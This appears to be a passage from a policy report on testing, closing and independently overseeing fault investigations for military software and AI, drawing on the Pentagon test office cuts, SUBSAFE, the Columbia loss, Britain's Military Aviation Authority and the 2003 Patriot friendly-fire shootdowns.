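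The 2017 losses may have been more alike in how people managed the aircraft. Lieutenant General Richard Felton, a former head of the safety authority, criticised Thales and the Ministry of Defence for "not fully understanding how the Watchkeeper works" and for making too little use of simulation and data. The comparison with AI is strong here, because officials can mistake a known trigger for a complete diagnosis with any software. The technical problem is probably harder with AI. Engineers could read Watchkeeper's landing rules and work out which combinations of movement and height would satisfy them, but they cannot do this with a learned component, so they are more likely to miss a second trigger.

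### When the software keeps changing

After any repair, engineers run regression tests, which repeat earlier checks to see whether the change has broken something that used to work. With hand-written code, they can sometimes show that a change affects only one function and focus their tests there. Retraining can alter every weight in a network, so they need to repeat all the tests.

A fix can raise a classifier's overall score while introducing dangerous new errors. Suppose the contractor retrains the classifier that mistook a lorry for a rocket launcher, and tests both versions on the same 1,000 pictures. The old version labels 950 correctly and the new one 955. The new version corrects 30 of the old errors but makes 25 new ones. If ten of the new errors are ambulances labelled as launchers, the retrained classifier may be more dangerous despite its higher score. The engineers should therefore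 compare the versions picture by picture and sort the new errors by the harm they could cause.

Test evidence also becomes outdated with each new version. If a force installs commercial models within 30 days of their release, as the January 2026 strategy calls for, the results of a month of testing may apply to a model that is about to be replaced. Engineers can still use the old results to choose which situations to try first, but those results cannot show that the new model handles them. Only automated tests are likely to be fast enough to repeat for every version.

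An AI agent that remembers earlier work may behave differently next week even if nobody has updated its software. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, all of which agents weaken. One is that a test result remains valid until somebody formally changes the system. Their example is a system that keeps a picture of the battlefield from one watch to the next. It passes on its own guesses and its observations to the incoming officer without marking which are which. Freezing its memory would keep the test results valid but would remove the ability that made the system useful.

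Another assumption is that repeated trials are independent. Each step an agent takes affects the next, and an agent with a memory can carry a mistake from one trial into several more. Richard and colleagues point out that correlated errors can make testers too confident. Suppose engineers run 300 clean trials in 30 batches of ten, and results in the same batch have a correlation of 0.5. A standard correction divides 300 by 1 + 9 × 0.5, which makes the trials worth about 55 independent ones. The upper limit on the failure rate then rises from 1 per cent to about 5 per cent. Clearing the agent's memory before every trial would make the trials more independent, but less like real use.

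Variation between runs can also be larger than the effect of a repair. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis of ten recent designs for coordinating several agents. For seven of them, the reported improvement was smaller than the variation between runs. Engineers should measure how much the old version's results vary before they claim that the new version is better.

These problems are already relevant to fielded systems. In June 2026 the Department of War launched Agent Network, which will use AI agents to scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders, and promised that it would undergo "rigorous testing". Richard and colleagues conclude that existing evidence can support narrow claims about such systems, for a defined task and setting, but not the claim that a whole system is safe. They reviewed published methods using invented military scenarios, and did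 not test Agent Network or any other fielded system. They also left out conventional image classifiers, which do not remember earlier missions and so avoid some of these problems.

### Closing a case and reopening it

Ending an investigation and closing the case are separate decisions. The boat's stopping rule can end the search for causes before anyone has shown that a repair works. Closing the case means that the navy can treat the fault as repaired and lift the restrictions. The technical authority should agree to that only when all of these conditions are met:

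1. The old software shows the fault in a test chosen in advance and the repaired software does not, over enough runs that a useless repair would pass less than 5 per cent of the time.
2. The engineers have listed everything they know of that could lead to the same dangerous action, and have tested each item or added an independent safeguard against the action itself.
3. A case-by-case comparison of the two versions has found no new error that could kill someone.
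4. Every boat has the repaired software or remains under restrictions, and the owners of other systems that share the software know about the fault.
5. The file records the conditions tested, the upper limit on the failure rate, the date when the evidence expires and the person responsible for renewing it.

The second condition comes from Watchkeeper. For the boat, it means looking beyond late radio messages to every way the software could order a hard turn. A separate device that stops the engine when another vessel comes too close would reduce the need to find them all. The expiry date and named owner follow a suggestion by Richard and colleagues for handling uncertainty that testing cannot remove. A boat whose software rarely changes might need new tests once a year, while an agent with a growing memory might need them every month.

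If the engineers never find a way to trigger the fault, they cannot meet the first condition. The case should then stay open, with restrictions and a current risk acceptance, even if nobody is working on it. The navy can still close it by replacing the faulty component, if the replacement passes its own tests.

The boat's stopping rule reopens the case whenever the contractor changes the steering software. If updates arrive every week, a full investigation after each one would be impossible, so the contractor should rerun the saved closure tests after every update, and the case should reopen only if one fails. For an agent, a change to its standing instructions or tools should also count as an update.

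A case should also reopen if the evidence expires without renewal, if the system moves into untested conditions, or if somebody finds a mistake in the simulator or the test data. For a fault that could kill someone, a single recurrence, including a near miss, is enough to reopen the case.

Less dangerous errors need a threshold for reopening the case, because some will recur by chance. Suppose the engineers closed the classifier's case on the claim that it mislabels no more than 1 per cent of vehicles, and an analyst checks 500 labels a month. At a 1 per cent error rate, the analyst would find about five errors in a typical month and ten or more in only about 3 per cent of months, so ten is a sensible threshold.

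Commanders may resist these triggers if they expect each one to take the boats away again. A reopened investigation should therefore start by replaying the new data, which is the cheapest stage of the original plan. Meanwhile, the boats can return to service under their earlier restrictions.

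## Giving investigators independence from the programme they examine

The engineer who reviews the boat's test plan and the technical authority who closes its case are useful only if they can disagree with the programme office without losing their budgets, jobs or access to the boat. Armed forces often call such people independent, but the word has at least four meanings, and an office can be independent in one sense but not the others.

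### Four kinds of independence

Investigators are financially independent if the programme they examine doesn't pay them and can't cut their budget. If the boat's programme office hires a reviewer by the week, the reviewer knows that asking an awkward question may end the work.

Investigators have an independent reporting line if their boss, who decides their pay and next posting, isn't judged on the programme's cost and schedule. Rank matters too, because a junior engineer with an independent boss may still find it hard to contradict an admiral.

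Access to evidence means investigators can copy the boat's logs, run its software and interview its makers without first asking the programme office. The power to stop use means they can tie the boat up, or restrict its use, until somebody answers their questions. Commanders resist this power more than the others, and they have a point, because the investigator is not accountable for the missions the boat misses.

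The National Transportation Safety Board gets its own funding from Congress, is independent of the Department of Transportation and can subpoena records. However, it can only recommend that others ground an aircraft or hold a ship in port. It also has no general role in military accidents, and examined the USS *John S. McCain* collision because a merchant tanker was involved.

### The cuts to the Pentagon's test office

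The closest American military equivalent is the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created it in 1983 after scandals over poorly tested weapons that had reached the troops or nearly done so, including the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. The services' own testers run most of the trials, but the office approves the test plans for major programmes, analyses the results and reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress. By law it can see any test data it considers necessary. A major weapon generally cannot enter full production until the director has reported on it, but the office cannot withdraw a weapon already in service.

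On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. A defence official told Military Times that it previously had 94 staff, 82 of them civilians. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons and used resources poorly. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

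Sources differ on the starting figure. The civilian posts listed in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) for May 2025 add up to 89, while two members of Congress, citing the slides from the same review, give 126. The sources agree that 30 civilian posts remained in June, and the office has since regained some.

| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
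| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Salaries can explain only a small part of the claimed saving. Cutting 96 posts, the largest figure given, would save $24 million a year if each post cost $250,000. Most of the $300 million would have to come from contracts and other spending. Spread over the 265 programmes the office was overseeing in fiscal 2024, $300 million is about $1.1 million per programme, roughly half the cost of diagnosing the swerving boat.

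Hegseth's order also ended all contractor support within seven days. Much of that support came from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre that stores the Pentagon's raw test data. The office could ask for contractors again after 60 days, subject to a review by the Deputy Secretary. According to GAO, the office's staff had trouble accessing the data for about two months. They still had their legal right of access and their reporting line to the Secretary, but the institute held the files and its contract had stopped.

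The remaining staff took on more programmes, some in kinds of warfare they did not know. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that they told GAO this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". The number of programmes under oversight fell from 265 to 173 in fiscal 2025. GAO attributes the drop to several factors, so the staff cuts may not explain all of it. The changes also streamlined some of the office's work.

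Oversight of fast-track programmes is a particular gap. In fiscal 2024 the office received $10.6 million to oversee more programmes on the "middle tier" pathway, a faster route for getting new equipment into service, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). By February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of roughly 110. Some of its staff suspect that the services could choose this pathway to avoid certain tests. This is unconfirmed, but fast pathways tend to attract software-heavy programmes.

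On the day the order became public, Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the cuts would endanger service members. In August 2026 she and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth again, asking what analysis lay behind the $300 million and who had produced it (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). They also complained that the office had lost its senior civilian deputies, who, according to GAO, had put it "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapon programmes. Lower-ranking staff now do the deputies' work.

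The May 2025 cuts did not stop testing, because the services have their own operational testers, who don't work for the programme offices and who already ran most of the trials. But these testers belong to the service that wants the weapon, so the Navy's testers are independent of the boat's programme manager but not of the Navy. Their capacity is also in doubt. Warren and Norcross wrote that the services were reducing it, and GAO lists as open a recommendation that the Navy make a cohesive plan to pay for the digital equipment its ship testers need. The services can probably make up for lost routine oversight of a familiar ship or vehicle, but they are badly placed to judge whether they asked for the wrong thing in the first place.

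A Senate committee had asked for the GAO review in its report on the 2026 defence bill, and GAO published it on 30 June 2026. The August letter came after that review and did not request a new one. By then the dispute had widened because the office had taken all its public annual reports off its website, as Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*. Those reports were one of the few places where outsiders could read an official account of a weapon's faults.

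Warren and Norcross asked for an answer to their letter by 26 August, but none seems to have been made public. The 2026 defence act already requires the Secretary to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. In June the office was still working out how many staff those duties would take. GAO has suggested that Congress consider whether the law should require some form of oversight for middle-tier programmes. The 2027 defence bill could settle this, but it was unfinished in mid-November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Democrats take over the committees in January 2027, and Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House committee, has named oversight of the department as its Democrats' top priority.

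### Who checks the Pentagon's AI

The test office covers major weapons, but most of the Pentagon's AI is smaller in scale. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, counts 378 AI projects across the department. The Chief Digital and AI Office and its Responsible AI Division are responsible for the safety of these projects. The division's guidelines are six tenets from a 2021 memorandum, including testing and continuous monitoring.

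The division has almost no independence. It belongs to the office whose main job is to spread AI through the department, and which must also measure deployment speed under the January 2026 memorandum. Until August 2025 that office reported to the Deputy Secretary of Defense, an arrangement that the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* describes as meant to produce an "empowered" AI chief. It now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering. The services and agencies carry out the guidelines with their own staff. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo and don't have the force of a department instruction, according to KJZZ.

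In GAO's survey of ten projects, most officials reported taking at least first steps towards the tenets, but four said their project's requirements were not aligned with them. GAO did not choose the projects at random, so the answers cannot show how common this is.

The findings on staff are firmer because they describe the whole division. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the division's seven vacant posts during the restructuring. Of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI, 29 were incomplete in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The council in which the services compare problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Four parts of the department said they had problems during those months that the others might have helped with. ExecutiveGov's *GAO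 Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* mentions inconsistent interpretations of the guidance as one kind of problem the council should settle.

The department agreed to give the council a charter and to address the vacancies, but had done neither by 22 October. If it does both, AI projects will get better advice. But an engineer who wants to know why a classifier mislabels lorries will still have nobody outside the project to ask, because neither change gives the division money for diagnosis, a right to see a project's logs or a way to restrict its use.

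### SUBSAFE after the loss of the Thresher

On 10 April 1963 the American submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a deep dive after a long stay in the shipyard, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy's inquiry concluded that a pipe joint in the engine room had most probably failed and let in seawater, which shorted electrical equipment and shut down the reactor. The crew then tried to blow water out of the ballast tanks, but moisture in the compressed-air system seems to have frozen and blocked the flow of air. Some later analysts think an electrical failure came first.

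The shipyard had warning of faulty joints in the *Thresher*. The submarine had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During her last stay, the yard tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on the condition that the tests did not delay the ship. About 14 per cent were substandard, which would mean more than 400 bad joints across the whole ship at the same rate. The yard stopped testing, and the ship sailed.

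In December 1963 the Navy created SUBSAFE, a certification programme deliberately limited to the parts that keep the sea out and the parts that bring a flooding submarine back to the surface. For each part, the builder must produce what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, a measurement or test result that somebody else can verify. An engineer's assurance that a weld is sound does not count. If later inspections fall behind, the Navy limits how deep the submarine may go.

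The Navy also divided the decision among three parties. The programme manager controls money and schedule, but may choose only among options that the technical authority has accepted. A separate safety office audits the evidence. A manager who is short of time can therefore drop a feature or deliver the ship late, but can't decide alone that testing 145 joints is enough.

In the 48 years before SUBSAFE, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat. Since then it has lost one, USS *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 with 99 men. The Navy had postponed some of *Scorpion*'s SUBSAFE work to get her back to sea sooner, and she was not SUBSAFE-certified. Nobody has established why she sank, so she may not be an example of what happens without the programme.

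Comparing this record with the 16 earlier losses exaggerates SUBSAFE's effect, because many of those losses involved primitive boats from before the Second World War. Between 1946 and 1963 the Navy lost three submarines. One burned after a battery explosion, another sank after a collision, and only the *Thresher* was the kind of loss that SUBSAFE is meant to prevent. If such a loss happened every 18 years on average, the chance of none in the 63 years since would be about 3 per cent. This is good evidence that SUBSAFE works, but the rate is estimated from a single sinking, and better steel and newer designs must explain part of the improvement.

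In the mid-1980s the Navy found that discipline in the programme had slipped, and in 1985 it set up the separate safety office to restore it. The original rules had been in force throughout, so it evidently took an outside auditor to keep people following them.

The comparison with AI is strong for SUBSAFE's division of powers but weaker for its evidence, because a yard can list and test every joint, whereas a classifier has no such list of parts. SUBSAFE's narrow aim still applies to AI. A navy could certify the independent device that stops the engine near another vessel, and require test results for it before every deployment, even though it cannot certify that the boat's steering software is safe in general.

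### The pictures nobody took of Columbia

The space shuttle *Columbia* lifted off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. NASA engineers saw the impact on film the next day but could not see the damage. Over the following days, engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing in orbit, which military telescopes or satellites might have taken.

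On 17 January 2003, the head of the group that studied launch films asked a shuttle manager for pictures of Columbia in orbit. Four days later a contractor's manager made the same request through a separate channel, and Rodney Rocha, a NASA structural engineer, e-mailed his superiors to ask whether the agency could "beg" for outside help. One request reached the Department of Defense, which began to look into it. On 22 January Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, asked colleagues whether anyone had an official requirement for pictures. Nobody she asked did, and NASA withdrew the request, apparently without discussion between her and the engineers who wanted them. On 1 February hot gas entered a hole in the wing during re-entry, and the shuttle broke up, killing its seven crew.

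The Columbia Accident Investigation Board pointed out that engineers had to prove the shuttle was in danger before they could get the pictures that would have shown it. The pictures could have changed what NASA did, since the board judged that a rescue by the shuttle *Atlantis* would have been difficult but feasible. Under the boat's stopping rule, the case for further investigation was about as strong as it could be, because the test was cheap and its result could have changed the decision.

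NASA had safety staff throughout, but they did little. The board observed that they were funded by the shuttle programme, whose decisions they were supposed to check. It recommended an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. This authority would control the technical requirements, decide alone whether to waive them, and decide what counts as an anomaly. The power to define anomalies would have mattered most for *Columbia*, because managers had come to treat foam strikes as a maintenance matter. The board took SUBSAFE as one of its models.

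NASA created the authority, and later reorganised it so that much of it worked through the engineering departments of its centres. Its first real test came in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and safety chief both declared that the next shuttle was not ready to fly because foam might still break off the tank. Michael Griffin, the administrator, overruled them because the crew could shelter in the space station if the shuttle was damaged, and because he feared that a long delay would force a rush later. The two men did not appeal, partly because the crew had that shelter, and the flight went well.

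In 2006 the doubts reached Griffin, the head of the agency, instead of staying in e-mails as they had in 2003. He made his decision in public and gave his reasons, so even if he was wrong, he could not later claim that nobody had told him.

The shuttle flew 22 more times before it retired in 2011, with no deaths. That record alone is weak evidence that the reform made flights safer, because two of the first 113 flights had ended in disaster, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights was already about two in three. NASA had also changed the tank, and crews now inspected the shuttle's heat shield in orbit. On the first flight after *Columbia*, a large piece of foam came off again, although the new authority already existed. The way NASA made the 2006 decision is much stronger evidence for the reform than the flights that followed. If Isaacman is right about why NASA was slow to call Starliner's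 troubles a mishap, that improvement in decision-making has not lasted everywhere.

### Britain's Military Aviation Authority

After *The Nimrod Review* attributed much of the neglect behind the loss of Nimrod XV230 to cost-cutting and reorganisation, Britain set up the Military Aviation Authority in April 2010. It writes the rules for military flying, audits compliance with them and approves the organisations that design and maintain the aircraft. It is outside the air force, army and navy chains of command but within the Ministry of Defence, which pays for it. It became part of the Defence Safety Authority in 2015.

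Britain also introduced "duty holders", named senior officers who are personally answerable for the risk to life in the aircraft they operate. A duty holder who thinks a risk is too high must reduce it, stop flying or refer it to the next officer up. An American risk acceptance is similar but covers one hazard at a time, whereas a duty holder answers for all the risks to life in their aircraft.

Britain has not lost another large aircraft to a fire like XV230's. It is hard to credit the authority with much of this, because the last Nimrods retired in 2011 and British forces ended combat operations in Afghanistan in 2014, so the old aircraft and the pressure to fly them were gone. All five Watchkeeper losses happened under the authority's oversight. It had the power to examine the landing logic before the first crash, but either nobody saw the danger or nobody thought it serious enough.

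The authority has been better at exposing old decisions. In 2012 two Tornado jets collided off Scotland, killing three airmen. The inquiry listed the lack of a collision-warning system among the contributing factors and described how the ministry had put off fitting one for years. An inquiry run by the air force alone might have examined only the crews' actions. But the authority could not buy the system itself, and the people who had delayed the system still controlled the budget.

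| Arrangement | Money | Reporting line | Access to evidence | Power to stop use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon test office | Own budget, which the Secretary proposes | Secretary and Congress | Wide in law, interrupted in 2025 | Can hold up full production only |
| Responsible AI Division | Part of the AI office's budget | The office that promotes AI | Depends on cooperation | None |
| SUBSAFE | Navy money | Separate from the programme manager | Builder must supply proof | Can withhold certification |
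| NASA technical authority | Partly outside the programmes | Chief engineer and administrator | Wide | Can refuse, but the administrator can overrule |
| Military Aviation Authority | Ministry money, not the aircraft projects' | Outside the services | Can audit | Can withdraw approvals |

None of the five has fully independent funding, including SUBSAFE, which has the best record. Unlike the others, SUBSAFE requires the programme to produce the evidence before the submarine dives, so missing evidence counts against the programme, whereas at NASA in 2003 it counted against the engineers. Three reforms are too few to prove that this requirement explains SUBSAFE's better record, which could also be due to SUBSAFE having had the most time and the narrowest task.

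### What independence costs

Hegseth's complaint about redundant functions should be taken seriously, because two teams that run the same test on the same board waste money. But a second investigation was worth paying for after the *McCain* collision, because it took an outsider, the NTSB, to make the design of the controls a matter for the Navy to correct. A second team is therefore worth its cost when it asks a question that the first has a reason to avoid. It can use the first team's data, as the Pentagon's test office mostly does.

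Independent checks also take time, and some take far too much. In April 2014 Britain stopped flying its air cadets' gliders because of doubts about their maintenance records. Two years later most were still on the ground, and many never flew again. The country could wait for gliders used to teach teenagers, but it could not wait that long for an air-defence system in wartime. The checks in the other cases needed little extra time. Asking for pictures of *Columbia* would not have delayed anything, because the shuttle was already in orbit. Testing more of the *Thresher*'s joints would have kept the submarine in the yard somewhat longer. Much of the delay that managers resent comes from checks at the end of a programme, when a bad result is expensive. In December 2025 GAO recommended that testers help to write a programme's buying strategy at the start. The department agreed, but had not changed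 its policies by the following March.

Outsiders may also not know the system well enough to ask good questions. Since the cuts at the Pentagon's test office, an analyst who has moved from ships to satellites is still formally independent but much less able to use that independence. The *Columbia* engineers knew the shuttle thoroughly and asked the right question within a day, but had nobody outside the programme who could get it answered. To keep that kind of knowledge in the investigation, the people who built the boat's software should go on investigating it, while somebody outside the programme decides whether they get access to the data and the boat.

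Of the objections, the cases best support the one about paperwork. The Nimrod's safety case missed the danger. SUBSAFE depends on certificates, and for about three decades a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength tests for more than 240 batches of steel castings for submarine hulls. Auditors saw documents that looked correct. The fraud was discovered in 2017, when a colleague preparing to take over her job noticed suspicious figures. No submarine is known to have failed because of it, but the Navy had to check the affected boats. In an AI programme, an independent engineer should therefore rerun a sample of the contractor's tests on the saved software, choosing the sample without notice. This takes an afternoon for a classifier and is much harder to fake than a report.

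### The least that a small programme could adopt

Suppose a team of twelve runs a drone-boat programme that updates its software every week. The team is too small to support a technical authority, a safety office and an audit staff, but it could get a useful amount of each kind of independence from one engineer at the service safety centre, shared with four other programmes. If that engineer costs $250,000 a year, each programme's share is $50,000, a fortieth of the price of the boat's eight-week diagnosis. The centre should pay for the engineer, so that no programme manager can end the arrangement.

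The boats would send their logs to storage that the safety centre controls, and the contractor would send every new software version there too. The engineer could then replay an event without asking anyone. The programme should put this arrangement in the contract, because the Barrier Removal Board can easily waive an internal rule, but the programme would have to give up something it had paid for to lose a contractual right. Keeping the data in the centre's storage also avoids the problem the Pentagon's test office had, where a contractor held the data and that contractor's own contract could end in a week.

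The engineer would report to the head of the safety centre and could write directly to the official above the programme manager. To stay familiar with the boats, the engineer would attend the weekly software review and occasionally go to sea with them. Somebody else should take over after two or three years, before the engineer starts to see the programme's habits as normal. The replacement may notice things the first engineer had stopped seeing, as happened at the foundry.

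A small programme will not accept an outsider who can shut it down, and perhaps it shouldn't. It would be enough to let the engineer put the boats into their most restricted workable mode for 72 hours after an event that could have killed someone, which is long enough to save the evidence and replay it. The commander could overrule this at once, but would have to sign the decision and give a reason, with a copy to the same senior official. Griffin did much the same in 2006. If the commander never overrules the engineer, the holds are probably well chosen or too rare. If the commander does so every month, the senior official should find out which of them is misjudging the risk.

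One engineer covering five programmes will miss things, particularly if two boats develop faults in the same week. The arrangement also doesn't fund long diagnoses, so the money for those would have to come from the reserve. If a programme will accept only one part of the arrangement, it should be the automatic copy of the logs and software, because a senior official can still find money or lend authority after an accident, but nobody can recover data that the boat has overwritten.

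## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003, step by step

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft ten days apart, killing three airmen. Commanders restricted the system after the first shootdown but kept it in use. According to the fullest account of those ten days, the way they restricted it contributed to the second shootdown.

### What the Army knew before the war

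Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it tracks and labels aircraft and missiles but fires only when an operator authorises it. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely, and its automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence a decision to fire.

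John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on studies of Patriot from the late 1970s. The studies suggested that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and when the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use that mode. Crews did use it in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a crew to control each step. Despite anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, the Army came out of the war trusting automatic mode more, much as the experiments on near misses would predict. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the dangers of automated air defence and urged Patriot's developers and trainers to be cautious, but he says he "got nowhere".

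Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's efforts to fit the system to its soldiers, reports that a series of the Army's own operational tests then showed Patriot misclassifying tracks, the moving objects on its radar. Software upgrades did not fully correct the fault, and the test findings did not reach operator training or tactics. Developers kept looking for a technical solution and assumed that operators would catch the errors, but no one tested whether they could. When tests revealed problems with human performance, officials often called them training issues to fix later, but rarely did fix them. Meanwhile, the Army had cut training for Patriot crews and staffed the crews with less experienced people.

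A second weakness, also well known, was in identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a radar station sends a coded signal and friendly aircraft reply automatically. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, found that the encrypted version, Mode 4, had performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises. The Board was "puzzled" that the problem had never attracted enough support for a proper fix, but offered no explanation. One possible reason is that Mode 4 depends on equipment in both aircraft and batteries, so no single programme office had to pay for the repair.

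### The Tornado on 23 March

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot missile hit it at about 18,000 feet, killing both crew members.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains how the battery mistook the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Patriot's computer classified tracks by their flight profile and other features, including whether they answered IFF. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered many types from around the world. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent.

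The battery's crew had been watching for ballistic missiles. They saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, queried the track by IFF and got no reply. They fired in self-defence, as the rules of engagement allowed.

The Patriot crew could see little else of the airspace. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. Nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, the simpler, unencrypted IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power that gave no warning in the cockpit, so its crew did not know the aircraft had stopped identifying itself as friendly.

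The Ministry of Defence says the battery had about a minute to decide, but Hawley says it had less than ten seconds. They may have counted from different moments. A minute might have been enough to ask the neighbouring battery what it could see. The British board of inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

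### The ten days between the shootdowns

Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot mistook it for an enemy battery and fired a missile at it. Nobody was hurt. *Machine Failing* quotes one pilot as saying afterwards, "We had no idea where the Patriots were." The British board later found that the Tornado's return route had also been planned without regard to the batteries. Commanders could have told pilots where the batteries were without first finding out why the computer misclassified aircraft.

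The published findings do not record what investigators had told Patriot units by 2 April. The British board worked alongside the Army's investigators, but its summary came out almost fourteen months after the Tornado was lost. Some of its findings would have been available much sooner, because the Patriot crew could have told an investigator on the first day that their communications equipment was missing, and a technician could have checked which IFF codes were loaded.

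According to Hawley, units began during those days to put their launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. The system could still track and classify, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Commanders apparently wanted a second look before each shot. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley says only that this became standard practice in some units after the "fratricides", the military term for attacks on one's own side. His later account places the second shootdown under the new arrangement, but he was not with the batteries and reconstructed these events afterwards.

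On 2 April the system falsely reported a ballistic missile. The tactical director, who ran the air battle from battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, he only wanted the launchers prepared, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The system already had a supposedly hostile track, so the first available launcher fired.

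The interceptor's own seeker searched for the missile but found a U.S. Navy F/A-18. The pilot, who was returning to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*, died instantly. The Register (2004) reports that two Patriots hit the aircraft. Hawley has never believed the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18.

Putting the launchers on standby limited the possible harm whatever the cause, but it also meant that a routine order to return them to ready could fire a missile. Such restrictions therefore need testing, much as software changes do. Engineers could have left a simulator in automatic mode, fed it a false missile track and returned a launcher to ready. If the simulator reproduced the launch sequence accurately, they would have seen the simulated launcher fire.

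A full diagnosis of the Tornado's loss might still have missed the fault that appeared on 2 April. Loading the Mode 1 codes and narrowing the criteria for anti-radiation missiles would have dealt with the conditions of the first shootdown, but the second began when the system detected a ballistic missile that did not exist. The two shootdowns were more alike in how crews used the system, relying on its labels with little time to question them.

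The days between the shootdowns may also have looked reassuring. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, so at the average rate they flew about 14,000 between 23 March and 2 April. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is roughly one in 20,000. But American Patriot units engaged only 11 targets in the whole campaign, and two of these, or 18 per cent, were friendly aircraft. The 18 per cent figure is more useful to a crew deciding whether to trust a hostile symbol. *Machine Failing* gives 25 per cent because it includes the F-16 incident, in which Patriot did not fire.

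After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley considers this impractical against ballistic missiles, which often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission. The rule effectively removed Patriot from combat. Patriot did not need to stop any more ballistic missiles, so the restriction did no harm, but commanders could not have known that in advance.

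### What the inquiries were asked

| Inquiry | What it examined | Main public findings |
|---|---|---|
| British board of inquiry | The loss of the Tornado | Eight contributory factors, including Patriot's criteria, rules, training and communications, and the aircraft's faulty IFF |
| U.S. Central Command | The loss of the Tornado | The aircraft's IFF failed and Patriot misidentified it; the crew followed the rules and was not negligent |
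| Defense Science Board | Patriot's performance throughout the campaign, including every friendly-fire incident | Poor IFF, poor sharing of information between systems, and too much automation for the conditions |

The British and Central Command findings became public on 14 May 2004. As American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports, Central Command concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures, and nobody was disciplined. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, but found that the rules were not robust enough to prevent a crew from firing on a friendly aircraft in self-defence, and counted them among the causes.

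The board had access to the Tornado's wreckage and data recorder, and to witness statements from both countries. It could not change Patriot, and its published recommendations deal mostly with British aircraft and joint planning, though it asked British liaison officers to follow up on American action. The senior officer who reviewed the board's report added that every aircraft should have its IFF checked after take-off, and that the cockpit warning should work in every type of failure.

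The Army held its own board of inquiry, whose reports are classified, but Hawley read them and quotes a few phrases. One calls Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard", but the British summary describes the Tornado battery's crew as "fully trained". Both can be right if the crew met an Army standard that was too low. The Army board also recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director for failing to stop the missile that hit the F/A-18. Hawley thought this unfair because the board judged the director with knowledge of the outcome that the director did not have at the time.

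The Defense Science Board had a much wider task: to assess Patriot's logistics, doctrine, training, personnel, operations and equipment, and to understand the causes of the friendly-fire incidents (*DSB Newsletter*, 2005). Its published summary calls Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success". Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage or deaths. That record explains why commanders were reluctant to switch Patriot off after losing one Tornado.

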